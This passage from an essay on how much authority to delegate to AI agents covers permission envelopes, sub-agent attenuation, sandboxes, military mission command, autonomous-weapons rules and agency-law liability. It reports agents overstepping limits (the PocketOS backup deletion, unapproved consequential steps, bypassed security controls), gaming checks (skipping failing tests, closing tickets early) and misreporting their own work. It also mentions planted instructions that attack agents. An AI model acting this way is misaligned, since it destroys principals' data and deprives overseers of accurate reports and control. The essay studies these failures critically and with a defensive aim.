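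Here A is the set of all actions available to the agent, and ∧ means "and". An action a belongs to the envelope D only if it fits what the principal asked for (σ), is based on acceptable evidence (ε), follows a permitted method (π) and falls within the authority the institution has given (ι). The agent acts alone inside the envelope, asks at its edge, and must refer the matter to someone or do nothing outside it.

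In one proposed example, an agent rebooks a business trip after a meeting moves. It must use the current travel policy and seat information less than fifteen minutes old. If the flight is domestic, the cabin stays the same and the extra fare is below a cap, it can reserve a seat and draft a message to the traveller without approval. It needs approval to rearrange an international trip.

Often nobody can be sure that an action meets the conditions. The agent may have misread the policy, for instance. Armesto and Kolb therefore give a second version, in which the certainty required depends on how much harm the action could do:

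D = { a ∈ A : Pr[σ(a) ∧ ε(a) ∧ π(a) ∧ ι(a)] ≥ α(R(a)) }

R(a) is the severity of the action, and the threshold α never falls as severity rises. The engineer might require 90% certainty for moving a file and 99.9% for deleting one permanently. The rule is stricter than it looks because all four conditions must hold at once. If each has a 97% chance of holding and they are independent, the chance that all four hold is about 89%, which is below the 90% the agent needs to move the file.

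The second version fits real work better, but it is less of a fixed limit. Someone or something has to estimate the probabilities, and if a language model does it, the limit is only as reliable as the model's estimates. Christodorescu and colleagues observe that a guard that correctly refuses access 99% of the time leaves 1% for an attacker to exploit. It seems safer to use probabilities for reversible actions and absolute rules for the rest.

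The engineer can tighten an envelope in the middle of a run without allowing anything new. If she makes any of its conditions stricter and leaves the others alone, the new envelope lies entirely inside the old one. This stops being true if she also adds a tool.

It is harder to stop permitted steps from adding up to something forbidden. A company may let one person both draft and approve payments, but not approve a payment they drafted. Armesto and Kolb add a condition on whole sequences of actions, which in the storage case might limit how much the agent may delete in total. Few systems do this well. Surapani and colleagues, who reviewed 89 sources, name limits on accumulated actions as one of two main unresolved gaps in agent authorisation.

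### Passing on less than one holds

An agent may hand parts of its task to sub-agents, which also need permissions. Under the security rule of attenuation, the agent may give them only narrower authority than its own. In practice it may sometimes pass on all the authority it has, but never more.

Suppose the storage agent starts a sub-agent to look for duplicate files.

| | Projects folder | Finance folder | Backups |
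|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer holds | List, read, move, delete | List, read, move, delete | List, read, move, delete |
| Task allows | List, read, move, delete | List | Nothing |
| Sub-agent requests | List, read | List, read | Nothing |
| Sub-agent receives | List, read | List | Nothing |

If E, T and Q are the sets of permissions in the first three rows, the sub-agent receives S = Q ∩ T, the permissions that appear in both the request and the task. T lies within E, so S ⊆ T ⊆ E. The engineer holds twelve permissions, the task includes five, and the sub-agent asks for four and gets three. It can't read the finance folder, even though the engineer can, because she didn't include that in the task. Time limits work the same way, so if the task's permissions expire at 2 a.m. and the sub-agent asks for access until 6, it gets access until 2.

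As long as the system enforces this rule, no sub-agent can do anything outside T, however many sub-agents there are and whatever they tell each other. So the engineer mainly needs to choose T well and set it before anyone can tamper with it. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes CapScope, a system for coding agents that sets such a limit before the agent has seen any project files or tool output, where a stranger might have planted instructions. When the agent later delegates work, it proposes how much authority the sub-agent should get, but that authority must fall within the limit.

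Attenuation does not automatically limit what sub-agents can do in total. If the task allows 100 gigabytes of deletions and three sub-agents each get a limit of 50, each limit is lower than the parent's, but together the sub-agents can delete 150. To enforce the original limit, the system has to divide the allowance among them or keep a shared count.

Agents' permissions can also be dangerous in combination. If one agent can read payroll data and another can email outsiders, together they can leak salaries, though neither could do so alone. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) proposes checking for such combinations when a company designs its agents' permissions, and Noyan's design forbids certain combinations outright.

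### Proof of what the principal authorised

The engineer's own system records what she has allowed the agent to do, but an outside service may detect only that someone has logged in with her password. South, Marro and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* for authenticated delegation, which would let other parties verify that they are dealing with an AI agent, that it acts for a particular person, and that this person has permitted what it is trying to do.

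South and colleagues propose extending existing login standards. The user first proves her identity to an identity provider, much as people now log in to one site with an account from another. She registers the agent there and issues a delegation token that identifies it and defines what it may do. The agent presents the token to a service, which can verify it with the identity provider. To buy a flight, the agent would use a booking service that stores the card details securely and enforces a spending limit. If the user instead gave the agent the card number and told it to stick to the budget, she would depend entirely on the agent's reliability.

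A payment mandate applies this to purchases. It is a signed record of what an agent may buy, for how much and until when. The engineer might authorise one year of archive storage, for at most $2,000, before Friday. A seller or payment provider that checks the mandate can refuse a bill for $2,100 or an order on Saturday. But it would have no grounds to refuse a bill for $1,990, even if another supplier charged $900 for the same storage.

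Signed records matter most after something goes wrong. Bucci and Lu want them to be good enough to trace each step from an action back to the person whose authority permitted it, so that nobody can credibly deny having granted it. The records also protect the engineer. If the seller charges $20,000, she can prove that she authorised $2,000. But a signature proves only that she granted the authority, not that she was wise to grant it or understood what it covered.

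### Limiting what the agent can reach

A sandbox is a closed environment that limits an agent's environmental reach by keeping its actions from affecting anything outside. Saltzer and Schroeder describe an early form, in which several programs share a computer but the hardware confines each to its own range of memory, so that each seems to have a machine to itself. A sandbox for an agent usually combines file isolation, which lets the agent see only a chosen set of files, with network isolation, which lets it connect only to chosen addresses or to none.

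File isolation and network isolation protect against different harms. Without file isolation, an agent could damage data unrelated to its task, and without network isolation, it could send out anything it reads. An agent that can read confidential files but has no network connection can do little with them. If it needs one connection, say to a price list, it could also send the files out through that connection.

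Sandboxes are hard to apply to agents that use a web browser as a person would. Rules about clicks and keystrokes are nearly useless because the same click can open a page or pay a bill. Christodorescu and colleagues discuss ceLLMate, a sandbox that checks the messages the browser sends to websites. A payment has to go out as one of these messages, so the sandbox can block it.

A read-only copy is the simplest way to let an agent work on valuable data. The agent can search and make mistakes without harming the original, though it can still leak what it reads. Copies also go out of date. A file that looked unused at midnight may be in use at six, so a person or program has to check again before acting on the agent's findings. A spending cap limits the financial damage, provided the bank or cloud provider enforces it and it covers total spending.

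Other measures make harm reversible. A snapshot records the state of a system so that its owner can restore it later. The agent's credentials must not work on the snapshots, or the agent could delete them along with everything else, as happened to PocketOS's backups. Delayed deletion is even simpler. The system moves deleted files to a bin and removes them permanently only after a set period. A principal can often also permit the reversible version of an action but not the final one. For example, the travel agent program may reserve a seat but not buy it, and a security agent may disconnect an infected computer but not wipe it.

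Being able to undo an agent's actions gives the engineer back some control, and for mistakes this may help more than another layer of permissions. But she can't undo sent emails or leaked data, and she has to notice other harm while the snapshot or the bin still exists.

### What the limits leave open

All of this assumes that the limits hold, which they sometimes don't. Even when they hold, each mechanism restricts only some of the four measures of scope.

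| Mechanism | What it limits | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Rules on tools, calls and arguments | Permissions | Bad choices among permitted actions |
| Authorisation from the task text (PAuth) | Permissions and task breadth | Unwise but precise tasks; vague tasks fall back on approval |
| Expiring access | Running time, for the access concerned | Damage done quickly |
| Attenuation | The permissions and reach of sub-agents | A ceiling that was too high to begin with |
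| Payment mandates | Permissions and the time for using them | Poor purchases within the terms |
| Sandboxes | Environmental reach | Harm inside, and leaks through any opening |
| Caps on totals | The amount of damage | Which files or payments make up the total |
| Snapshots and delayed deletion | How long damage lasts | Leaks, messages and harm found too late |

Task breadth is the measure that these mechanisms limit least. PAuth narrows it only by requiring a precise request. The others leave the agent free to interpret the goal and are meant to limit the damage that any interpretation can do. That works if the worst permitted outcome is tolerable, but not if the agent needs access to valuable things to be useful, because the same permission then covers both the right action and the wrong one. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that MiniScope doesn't prevent an attacker from inducing extra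 calls within a scope that the user has granted, and describe this as a trade-off between finer control and more work for the user.

Defenders of fixed limits can reply that the person who grants the access should answer for the risk, as with the licence at Tymshare. This seems right when she could have granted less, but when the job needs the access, she would also have to answer for the agent's judgement.

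### The storage case

On this view, the engineer wouldn't let the agent use her administrator account. She would give it its own identity, with permission to list the names, sizes, owners and dates of files, but not to open them. It would work in a sandbox with no internet connection, and its access would expire at six in the morning. It could move files to the bin, but only from her team's folders, and no more than 500 gigabytes in total. The system would empty the bin after ninety days, and the agent couldn't empty it. The backups would be under a different account. She could then go home, with no prompts to answer.

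The finance department's archive is safe if it is in that department's folder. Neither the agent nor the engineer needs to realise that it is important. But suppose someone in finance saved it in an engineering folder three years ago because there was space. It looks abandoned, it is in a permitted folder and it is well under the limit, so the agent can put it in the bin without breaking any rule. The engineer can restore it in a minute if the auditors ask for it within ninety days. After that it is gone, and if they ask for it she will have to explain why she thought ninety days was enough.

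## The case for stating intent and leaving the method open: military mission command

The agent that moved the finance department's archive to the bin kept to every limit the engineer had set. She had told it what it could touch but not what the clean-up was for, so nothing in its instructions indicated that the archive was worth far more to the company than the storage it took up. Armies have faced a similar problem for two centuries. Because a general can't approve every decision of a distant battalion or write rules for everything it might run into, he tells its commander what the operation should achieve and why. He leaves the method to the commander but remains responsible for what the battalion does.

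Applied to AI agents, mission command would let a principal delegate fairly broad tasks. She would state the purpose, set a few firm boundaries and keep checking the work. She would still answer for the outcome, even though she had not approved each action.

### From Jena to current doctrine

Mission command comes from the Prussian practice of *Auftragstaktik*, or mission-type tactics. After Napoleon beat the Prussians at Jena in 1806, reformers looked for a way to command large armies spread over wide areas. They realised that officers in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff, and would react faster if allowed to decide for themselves. The U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (2019), the service's main publication on the subject, traces the idea through decades of debate and three wars to the German drill regulations of 1888. A superior gave a clear goal, the resources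 to reach it and a time limit. Subordinates chose the method and had to adapt to what they saw, even if that meant violating earlier instructions.

The publication's American example is a letter from Ulysses S. Grant to William T. Sherman in April 1864. Grant told Sherman to break up the Confederate army facing him and then damage the enemy's war resources as far inland as he could. He left the method to Sherman but asked to see his plan as early as possible. Sherman sent it within a week and explained how it served Grant's larger aim, so Grant could check that Sherman had understood him before the campaign began.

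In the modern doctrine, the purpose goes into the commander's intent, a short statement of why the operation is happening and what the situation should look like when it ends. It may also list a few key tasks. Commanders write it themselves, and it should be short enough for soldiers two levels down to remember. Suppose a battalion must take a bridge so that the rest of the division can cross the river by dawn. If the enemy blows up the bridge, the battalion can no longer complete its task, but if it knows the purpose, it can look for a ford.

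The intent is part of a mission order, which sets out the results a subordinate must achieve but not how to achieve them. The order also contains control measures that coordinate units and keep them out of each other's way, such as boundaries between units and phase lines, which are drawn on a map to help coordinate movement. Commanders use more of these measures when timing matters. During an air assault, for example, they control the flight and landing tightly but allow more freedom on the ground.

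Commanders therefore decide how much freedom to give for each operation. The U.S. Army tells them to allow as much as the acceptable risk permits, and to consider the unit's training, how far they trust it, how much understanding they share with it, and how legally or ethically ambiguous the situation is.

### Competence, trust and shared understanding

Mission command works only if subordinates are competent, which commanders judge from training and past assignments. Commander and subordinate must also trust each other, and according to the doctrine there are few shortcuts to building that trust. Finally, they need a shared understanding of the situation and the purpose. Soldiers get much of this from common schooling and a common professional language, so an order can leave out what everyone already knows.

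The Allied landings in Sicily in July 1943 show what is possible under these conditions. Winds of up to 40 knots scattered 3,400 American paratroopers far from their drop zones. Small parties didn't wait to regroup before cutting communication lines, blocking roads and attacking whatever enemy positions were nearby. German reports put their numbers at up to ten times the real figure. Nobody had approved these actions individually, but the men knew what their landing was meant to accomplish.

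The doctrine calls this disciplined initiative and treats it as a duty. Subordinates should contact their commander if there is time. If they can't decide whether to ask first or act on a passing opportunity, they should act, provided the action fits the commander's intent.

This rule would be dangerous for most agents. When the PocketOS agent met an unexpected obstacle, it acted to get its job done without waiting for guidance, roughly as a good lieutenant would. Armies accept mistaken initiative because hesitation in battle can get people killed. But leaving an unused file in place for another day does the engineer almost no harm, while deleting the wrong one may be irreversible. An agent working for her should instead stop when in doubt.

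### Who answers for the subordinate

Commanders can delegate authority but not responsibility. According to the U.S. Army, they remain legally and ethically responsible for what their subordinates do and fail to do, and a mission order doesn't relieve them of the duty to check. Delegation makes subordinates responsible too, since they answer to the commander for how they use the authority they receive.

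Most of this is role responsibility. A colonel whose supply trucks arrive late has to explain it to his general, even if he did nothing wrong. Punishing a commander for a crime requires more, and courts have been working out how much more since the Second World War.

General Tomoyuki Yamashita took command of the Japanese army in the Philippines in October 1944. Over the following months, Japanese troops killed many thousands of civilians, especially in Manila. A US military commission tried Yamashita for failing to control his men and sentenced him to death. The charge didn't allege he had ordered the killings, and he said he hadn't known about them. In *In re Yamashita* (1946), the US Supreme Court upheld the commission's authority to try him, and held that commanders must take the measures within their power to protect prisoners and civilians. Justice Frank Murphy dissented, objecting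 that American forces had done everything they could to destroy Yamashita's communications and his control over his troops, and that the United States was now condemning him for lacking control.

Murphy's objection is the control condition applied to a general. Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court, partly meets it. A military commander is criminally responsible for crimes by forces under his effective control only if all of these are true:

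- The crimes resulted from his failure to control the forces properly.
- He knew, or in the circumstances should have known, that they were committing crimes or about to do so.
- He failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures within his power to prevent or stop the crimes, or to report them to authorities who could investigate and prosecute.

A commander can be responsible for a crime without having approved it or even known about it. He answers for it because he had the power to prevent or punish it, had reason to investigate, and did too little. This makes command responsibility stricter than ordinary blame for one's own acts but narrower than an employer's liability, which can apply even if the employer was not at fault.

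The court has taken the limits of a commander's power seriously. In 2016 it convicted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese militia leader, over murders, rapes and pillage by troops he had sent to the Central African Republic. A majority of the appeals judges acquitted him two years later, partly because the trial judges had paid too little attention to how hard it is for a remote commander to investigate crimes by troops in a foreign country.

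An engineer whose agent deletes the wrong data overnight could be judged in a similar way. She would be to blame if she could have limited or stopped the agent, ignored or never looked for warning signs that were there, and did less than she reasonably could. To meet the knowledge requirement in Article 28, it is enough that a military commander should have known of the crimes, but a civilian superior must have known of them or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them. An engineer who never opened the agent's log would probably escape blame under the civilian standard but not under the military one. The military standard seems fairer if reading the log was part of her job.

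### Autonomous weapons

Armies also have to decide how much freedom to give machines. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems and international humanitarian law* explains that it strikes when its sensors detect something that fits a general description of a target. The person who launches it doesn't choose the specific target or know exactly when and where it will strike. When the engineer goes home and leaves her agent running, she is in much the same position.

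The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, as revised in January 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve each strike. Testing must show that a weapon completes its attacks within a time frame, an area and other limits that match the intentions of its commander and operator. If it can't, it must break off the attack or get the operator's input before continuing. Senior officials must also approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use, though some with a narrow purpose are exempt, such as supervised systems that intercept missiles fired at a staffed base.

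The directive thus turns a commander's intent into limits that engineers can test. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) would go further. In March 2026 it called for a treaty banning autonomous weapons that are designed or used to target people directly, and any whose workings and effects nobody can sufficiently understand, predict or explain. For all other autonomous weapons, it wants limits on the types of target and on the duration, area and scale of operation, with use restricted to situations where no civilians or civilian objects are present. It also wants effective supervision and the ability to intervene and deactivate the weapon in time.

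Most of these limits have a counterpart in the storage case. Limits on target types resemble permissions, limits on duration resemble limits on running time, and limits on scale resemble a cap on total deletions. Limiting the area and requiring that no civilians be present correspond to limits on environmental reach. The proposed restrictions don't address task breadth directly, perhaps because even an autonomous weapon has a narrow job compared with an agent told to cut costs.

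Setting limits beforehand may not be enough either. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* argues that human input at earlier stages can't replace control while a weapon is in use. The user has to understand both the weapon and its surroundings, and designers may have to slow the weapon to human speed.

No treaty yet imposes such limits. At a five-day UN conference in Geneva in November 2026, a clear majority of states initially backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. The conference works by consensus, so any state can block a decision. According to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, the draft on the final night no longer promised a treaty, only to "negotiate" an instrument including "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and the final text omitted them. States instead agreed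 to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" of uncertain legal status. The 128 countries will keep talking until 2028 (Stanciuc, 2026, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*). Until then, the limits depend on the general laws of war and on national policies such as the American directive.

Military practice therefore supports wide delegation less than it first appears to. Armies extend mission command to people they have trained for years, while the rules they apply or debate for machines concern limits and human control. A storage agent that invents its own methods might well fail the predictability test that the Red Cross proposes for weapons. A company can arguably accept more uncertainty than an army should, since deleting files is less serious than killing people, but this supports wider freedom only where mistakes do little harm.

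### How an agent differs from a subordinate

The threat of prison deters soldiers from committing crimes, and commanders have a duty to punish or report the crimes that soldiers do commit. An agent can't be guilty of a crime, so Article 28 doesn't literally apply to anyone who uses one. A rough equivalent of the duty to punish would be to stop the agent, withdraw its access, keep the logs and report the harm. These steps may prevent a repetition, but an agent can't share responsibility as a soldier does with his commanders, so all of it falls on people, whether the engineer, her company or the developer.

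An agent's competence is also harder to judge. A commander who has seen a lieutenant handle a difficult river crossing can expect him to manage an easier one. Agents are less consistent. The same model may write an excellent program to find duplicate files and then miss that a backup is meant to be a duplicate. The engineer can learn more by trying the agent on a copy of the data, much as the U.S. Army advises commanders to use mission orders most in training, when mistakes have minor consequences. But the results apply only to similar tasks, and she may have to repeat the trial when the supplier replaces the model.

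Shared understanding is probably the largest difference. Military orders can be short because the people giving and receiving them already share so much knowledge. The engineer's colleagues know that finance keeps unusual things in unexpected places, that auditors come in spring, and that nobody touches the legal department's files without asking. The agent has only her instructions, what it can read, and what it learned in training about companies in general. A brief order that would be enough for a colleague therefore leaves out most of what the agent needs.

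### What users report

These weaknesses show up in complaints from people who use agents. For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, many of them about coding, written between January 2025 and June 2026. They looked for delegation failures, where an agent carries out a task in a way its user didn't expect or want, and excluded cases where the agent lacked the ability. They developed 23 categories of failure, then used a language model to search all the posts. It found 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts. When checked against human reviewers on a small sample, about 95% of the failures it reported were correct, but it missed about a third of the failures in the sample.

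| What the agent did | Share of reported failures |
|---|---|
| Kept running without making progress | 15.4% |
| Broke an explicit instruction | 13.0% |
| Departed from the agreed or expected course | 11.5% |
| Misreported what it had done | 10.3% |
| Did work outside the task | 7.5% |
| Took a consequential step without asking | 4.2% |
| Passed a check but missed its purpose | 1.9% |
| Asked when it should have gone ahead | 1.2% |

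Some of these failures are what a Prussian officer would expect from a badly written order. One user told an agent to make failing software tests pass, and it marked the tests to be skipped. The user had stated the task but not the purpose, which was working software. A company measured its agent on how quickly it resolved customer support tickets, so the agent closed tickets before customers had confirmed that their problems were fixed. Another user wanted only advice on a document, but the agent began rewriting it.

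But the three categories that look most like failures of intent (extra work, unapproved steps and missed purposes) make up only about 14% of the total, while broken instructions and departures from the expected course make up about 25%. The posts don't show how precise each user's instructions were, so the study can't establish how many failures a clearer purpose would have prevented. Many agents in the study still went wrong when the user had been explicit. A statement of intent also wouldn't reliably stop an agent from repeating the same steps without making progress, whereas a time limit would.

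The figures are shares of what people chose to post and don't measure how often agents fail. Over the 18 months, broken instructions and similar failures fell from 31% to 21% of the reports, while the share involving wasted time and money grew. Mittal and colleagues suggest that models may have become better at following instructions, leading users to give them larger tasks.

The researchers also surveyed 73 people who often delegate to agents. Each rated realistic descriptions of five kinds of failure, so each kind had only 14 to 17 raters. Agent behaviour that raters considered more serious also tended to be harder to notice (the rank correlation was −0.61). They rated bypassing a security control as the most serious, and taking a consequential step without asking was among the failures that seemed both severe and hard to catch. This is a problem for anyone who relies on "should have known",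 because an overseer may have little chance of noticing the failures that matter most, particularly if she depends on the agent's own account of its work.

The survey also asked what people would do about a failure. Rewriting the instructions was the most common answer, at 36% of the long-term remedies. Users who had experienced a failure favoured this or more checking, while those who had only imagined one were more inclined to restrict permissions. After a failure, one user began to spell out the boundaries of each task, added an automatic check, and inspected the changes directly instead of trusting the agent's summary.

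### Intent within hard limits

Defenders of mission command can reply that none of this counts against the doctrine, because it never recommended combining a vague order with unlimited means. The U.S. Army distinguishes accepting a risk from gambling, which means risking the force without a reasonable level of information about the outcome. Commanders also tighten control when a unit is poorly trained or they have little reason to trust it. A principal who writes "cut costs" and gives an agent administrator rights has skipped most of what the doctrine requires. She should use many control measures with an unproven agent and relax them only as it does well on similar work.

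This is convincing, but it brings the view much closer to that of the security engineers. Software has to enforce the limits, since in about one in eight reported failures the agent broke an instruction. Mission command adds guidance for choices within those limits. With a good statement of purpose, an agent can sometimes work out which of two permitted deletions would be foolish, which it can't do from its permissions alone. The military model also requires the principal to stay informed once the run has begun and to intervene when something looks wrong, even if the agent has stayed within its permissions.

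### The engineer's order

The engineer could keep the sandbox, the restricted account and the ninety-day bin, and give the agent a mission order as well.

| Part of the order | What she writes |
|---|---|
| Purpose | We pay for storage we don't need. Lower the bill without losing anything that staff, customers, auditors or courts may ask for. |
| End state | The bill is 20% lower by the end of the month, and we can restore every file you have moved. |
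| Method | Yours to choose. Send me your plan before you move anything. |
| Limits | Engineering folders only, at most 500 gigabytes, finished by 6 a.m. The system enforces these. |
| When in doubt | Leave the file where it is and ask its owner. |
| Report | List every file moved, with your reason, and anything you were unsure about. |

If the files in the misplaced archive have names like "ledger" or "invoices", an agent that knows about the auditors now has a reason to leave them alone and ask finance. If someone named the folder "old stuff", the agent may still move it. The engineer then has ninety days to notice, and she should compare the system's record with the agent's report, because some agents misreport what they have done. She may not be able to do this for twenty agents. If the record shows that someone in finance last edited the folder and she doesn't look into it, she is in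 the position of a commander who should have known. If nothing in the record points to finance, she still has to explain the loss to her company, but it is much harder to say what she did wrong.

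## The case for holding the principal liable whatever the scope

An engineer who loses the finance archive despite a careful mission order may have done nothing wrong, but somebody still has to bear the loss. Private law, which settles disputes between people and companies, often assigns losses regardless of blame. If a delivery driver carelessly hits a pedestrian, his employer has to pay, even if it chose and trained him well.

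Some lawyers would let a principal delegate as much as it liked to an AI agent but make it pay for any harm the agent caused, because it chose to use the agent and keeps the profits. Regulators would not have to decide how many permissions are too many. A company that expects to pay for its agent's mistakes has good reason to choose a sensible scope itself, and it probably knows its own business better than a regulator does.

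Liability also helps principals, because it makes other people willing to deal with their agents. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) argues that if principals could keep the gains from their agents' deals and refuse to answer for the harms, nobody could trust an agent.

In the storage case, the company is legally the principal. The engineer is its employee, so she is also an agent, in the older sense of a person who acts for someone else.

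### The rules for human agents

American courts often rely on the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a non-binding summary of the case law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars. According to *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), agency arises when a principal and another person agree that the other person will act on the principal's behalf and under its control.

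An agent has actual authority to do something if he reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants him to do it. That authority covers whatever is necessary or incidental to the job. In an example from Open Casebook's *Agency Law* (2025), a law school text, someone who has to drive a package across the country may buy fuel at the principal's expense. But an assistant given five dollars to fetch a coffee probably has no authority to buy a $12,000 espresso machine on the boss's account.

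An agent has apparent authority when an outsider reasonably believes the agent is authorized and that belief can be traced to something the principal said or did. A company can therefore owe money on a deal it had forbidden. Suppose a purchasing clerk has ordered storage from the same supplier for years, and his company has always paid. In March the company tells him to get permission for orders over $5,000, but it doesn't tell the supplier. In April he orders $8,000 worth without permission. He had no actual authority, but the supplier reasonably believed he could order as before, so the company has to pay. It can try to recover its loss from the clerk, who had a duty to stay within his authority.

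This is less harsh on the company than it may seem, because it could have prevented the problem with one email to the supplier. For the same reason, an agent whose authority is withdrawn keeps his apparent authority until outsiders have reason to know of the withdrawal. A seller can't see a spending limit in an AI agent's instructions either. Putting the limit in a payment mandate that the seller can check is much safer, because a seller who has read the limit can't reasonably believe that the agent may exceed it.

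Other rules cover torts, which are civil wrongs such as careless injury. An employer is liable for torts that employees commit within the scope of their employment, meaning while doing assigned work or something else under the employer's control. A driver who speeds to finish his round is still acting within that scope, even if his employer has told him never to speed. He is outside it if he pursues an independent course of conduct that serves no purpose of his employer. Lawyers call this liability vicarious because the employer is held liable for someone else's wrong.

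A principal can also be liable for its own carelessness in selecting, training, supervising or otherwise controlling an agent. Kolt (2025) notes in *Governing AI Agents* that this rule applies well beyond acts the principal authorised, but only to foreseeable harm. The rule would fit the choice of an AI agent's scope, since giving an untested agent administrator rights seems much like giving a new employee the keys to the safe.

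An agent may appoint a subagent only with authority to do so. According to Kolt, the agent normally needs a reasonable belief that the principal consents, or an emergency in which it can't reach the principal. The appointing agent then answers to the principal for what the subagent does.

### Why AI agents fit badly

All these rules assume that the agent is a person, which in law can include a company or a government. An AI agent is not a legal person. It can't consent to the relationship, it owns nothing, and nobody can sue it. So a company can't recover its loss from an AI agent the way it might from the clerk who ordered too much storage. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), which deals largely with Indian law, concludes that because an AI agent can't owe its principal a duty, the law has to place the duty elsewhere. No AI agent can answer for the sub-agents it starts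 either, so responsibility for them has to go back up the chain until it reaches a person or a company.

The rules also depend on what the agent believed or intended, which is hard to establish for software. Vogel (2026), in *Your AI assistant is acting in your name. Who signed off?*, describes an investor who asked an AI assistant to find open dinner reservations. It booked a table, and he ended up with a $200 cancellation fee. A human assistant given the same instruction would probably have had no actual authority to book. To decide whether the AI assistant had that authority, a court would have to ask what the assistant reasonably believed "find" to mean, and that question may not make sense.

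A court can avoid much of this by treating the AI agent as a tool and the investor as the person who booked the table. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* expects courts to take roughly this approach and hold the deploying company to what its agent does, though it adds that "the hard question is scope". Some legislatures settled the basic point for contracts long ago. A Connecticut statute, for example, allows electronic agents to form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents were doing.

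A more serious problem is that agency law often links a principal's liability to its control. Kolt quotes a warning by the legal scholar Matthew Oliver that the more autonomous an agent is, the less likely its principal is to be liable for its torts. If courts applied this to AI, operators could avoid liability by failing to control their agents. The engineer's company would then be safest legally if it gave the agent the widest scope and did not monitor it. This is probably the best argument for making principals liable whatever the scope.

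### How scholars would adapt the law

Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* that the law should presume a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, rather than ask what it intended. The law would hold the people behind the program to objective standards such as reasonable care. Nobody could lower their duty by using an AI agent in place of a human. For example, a financial adviser who owes clients the highest standard of care would still owe it if software chose the investments.

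Ayres and Balkin would extend this liability to designers and to companies that host a program for others, which raises the question of who pays when several parties are involved. Kolt suggests asking who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to compensate for it. By this test, the developer might pay for harm from a flaw that only its own safety tests could have found, and the engineer's company might pay for harm that resulted from granting too much access. Kolt also doubts that liability should be limited to foreseeable harm, because agents are so unpredictable.

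Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, argue for using agency law as a list of problems to prevent, often through software, rather than applying it directly. An online shop, for instance, can limit agents to a fixed set of requests. They also mention a company founder whose AI software quoted customers the wrong prices. He honoured the quotes and kept testing the software to prevent further errors. Defenders of liability hope principals will behave this way, although apparently no court made the founder do so.

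Others would change the AI's legal status. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes special corporations, called A-corps, through which people would deploy capable agents. Victims could sue the corporation. Its owners would have limited liability, but courts could still hold them personally liable in some cases, as they can with ordinary companies.

Shruti Rajagopalan doubts that legal personhood for AI agents would help. In an abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), she notes that law has recognised nonhuman persons for two thousand years, from Roman associations to corporations and rivers, but that they have always acted through human officeholders whom the law could find, question and replace. Without such officeholders, a new legal status gives courts little to enforce against. Gervais and Nay (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *The Phantom Agent*, arguing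 that the law can attribute an AI's conduct to people or institutions without making the AI a person, and that this achieves most of what supporters of personhood want.

### Negligence and strict liability

These proposals do not specify how much a victim must prove. Under negligence, the victim has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care, while under strict liability the victim only has to show that the agent caused the harm.

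Scope matters a great deal under negligence because it is evidence of how much care was taken. *Acting with AI* (2026) discusses an agent that is asked to arrange speaking access or meetings at Davos and commits its user to a five-figure sponsorship. According to the paper, a general request like this should not authorise such a commitment. The developer or deployer may be liable if the agent could negotiate without a spending cap, limits on its authority or a confirmation step. But a user who knowingly gave it blanket authority to sign contracts may have to share the loss. The main evidence would be the log of the agent's instructions and actions. An engineer who sets checkpoints and caps therefore also helps her company defend itself against a claim.

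Under strict liability, the company pays for harm its AI agent causes even if it set excellent limits on the agent. Those limits still save the company money by making harm rarer. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) reports that Anat Lior, another legal scholar, defends strict liability for AI by analogy with an employer's liability for employees. The analogy is imperfect, because an employer usually pays only if the employee did something wrong, such as driving carelessly. A court that followed it closely would have to decide what counts as careless for an AI agent. Full strict liability avoids that question but makes the company pay for accidents that no human or machine could have avoided.

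An invented example shows how the rules affect the choice of scope. A hosting company is considering three ways to let an agent clear out its customers' old files:

| Scope | Yearly saving | Expected harm to customers | Saving minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent proposes deletions, a person approves | $10,000 | $1,000 | $9,000 |
| Agent moves files to a 90-day bin | $30,000 | $5,000 | $25,000 |
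| Agent deletes files permanently overnight | $40,000 | $25,000 | $15,000 |

With no liability, the company would choose permanent deletion, because it would keep the $40,000 and its customers would bear the harm. Strict liability would make it pay for the harm, so it would choose the bin, which is also best overall. A negligence rule leads to the same choice if courts consider permanent deletion careless and the bin careful. The company would then keep the full $30,000 from the bin, and the customers would bear the remaining $5,000 of harm.

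So the two rules can produce the same scope, but negligence requires courts to know what a careful scope is. If they mistakenly accepted permanent deletion as reasonable, the company would choose it. Negligence may also encourage too much delegation. Suppose the bin were the only option and saved just $4,000. The agent would then do more harm than good, and the company would avoid using it under strict liability but not under negligence.

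But strict liability works only if victims discover the harm and the company can pay for it. Vogel cites a public record of 59 incidents since July 2025, in which the median incident took 70 days to come to light. A start-up with $10,000 in the bank can't lose much more than that, even if its agent could do a million dollars' worth of damage. *How to Count AIs* adds that liability deters nothing when preventing the harm would have been impracticable. This is a little too strong, since liability might still lead the company not to use an agent for that job, though it might also lead the company to give up useful work that carries a small risk.

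Negligence generally requires foreseeable harm, which can be hard to show when an AI agent causes it. According to *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), which discusses UK law, an agent may make hundreds of decisions after a single prompt, and its user can't always foresee them. This should become less of an obstacle as the risks become better known. After the PocketOS deletion, a company that gives an agent access to its customers' data can hardly claim that nobody could have foreseen a similar loss. Still, as with moral blame, much depends on how specifically the company had to foresee the harm.

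### The law in December 2026

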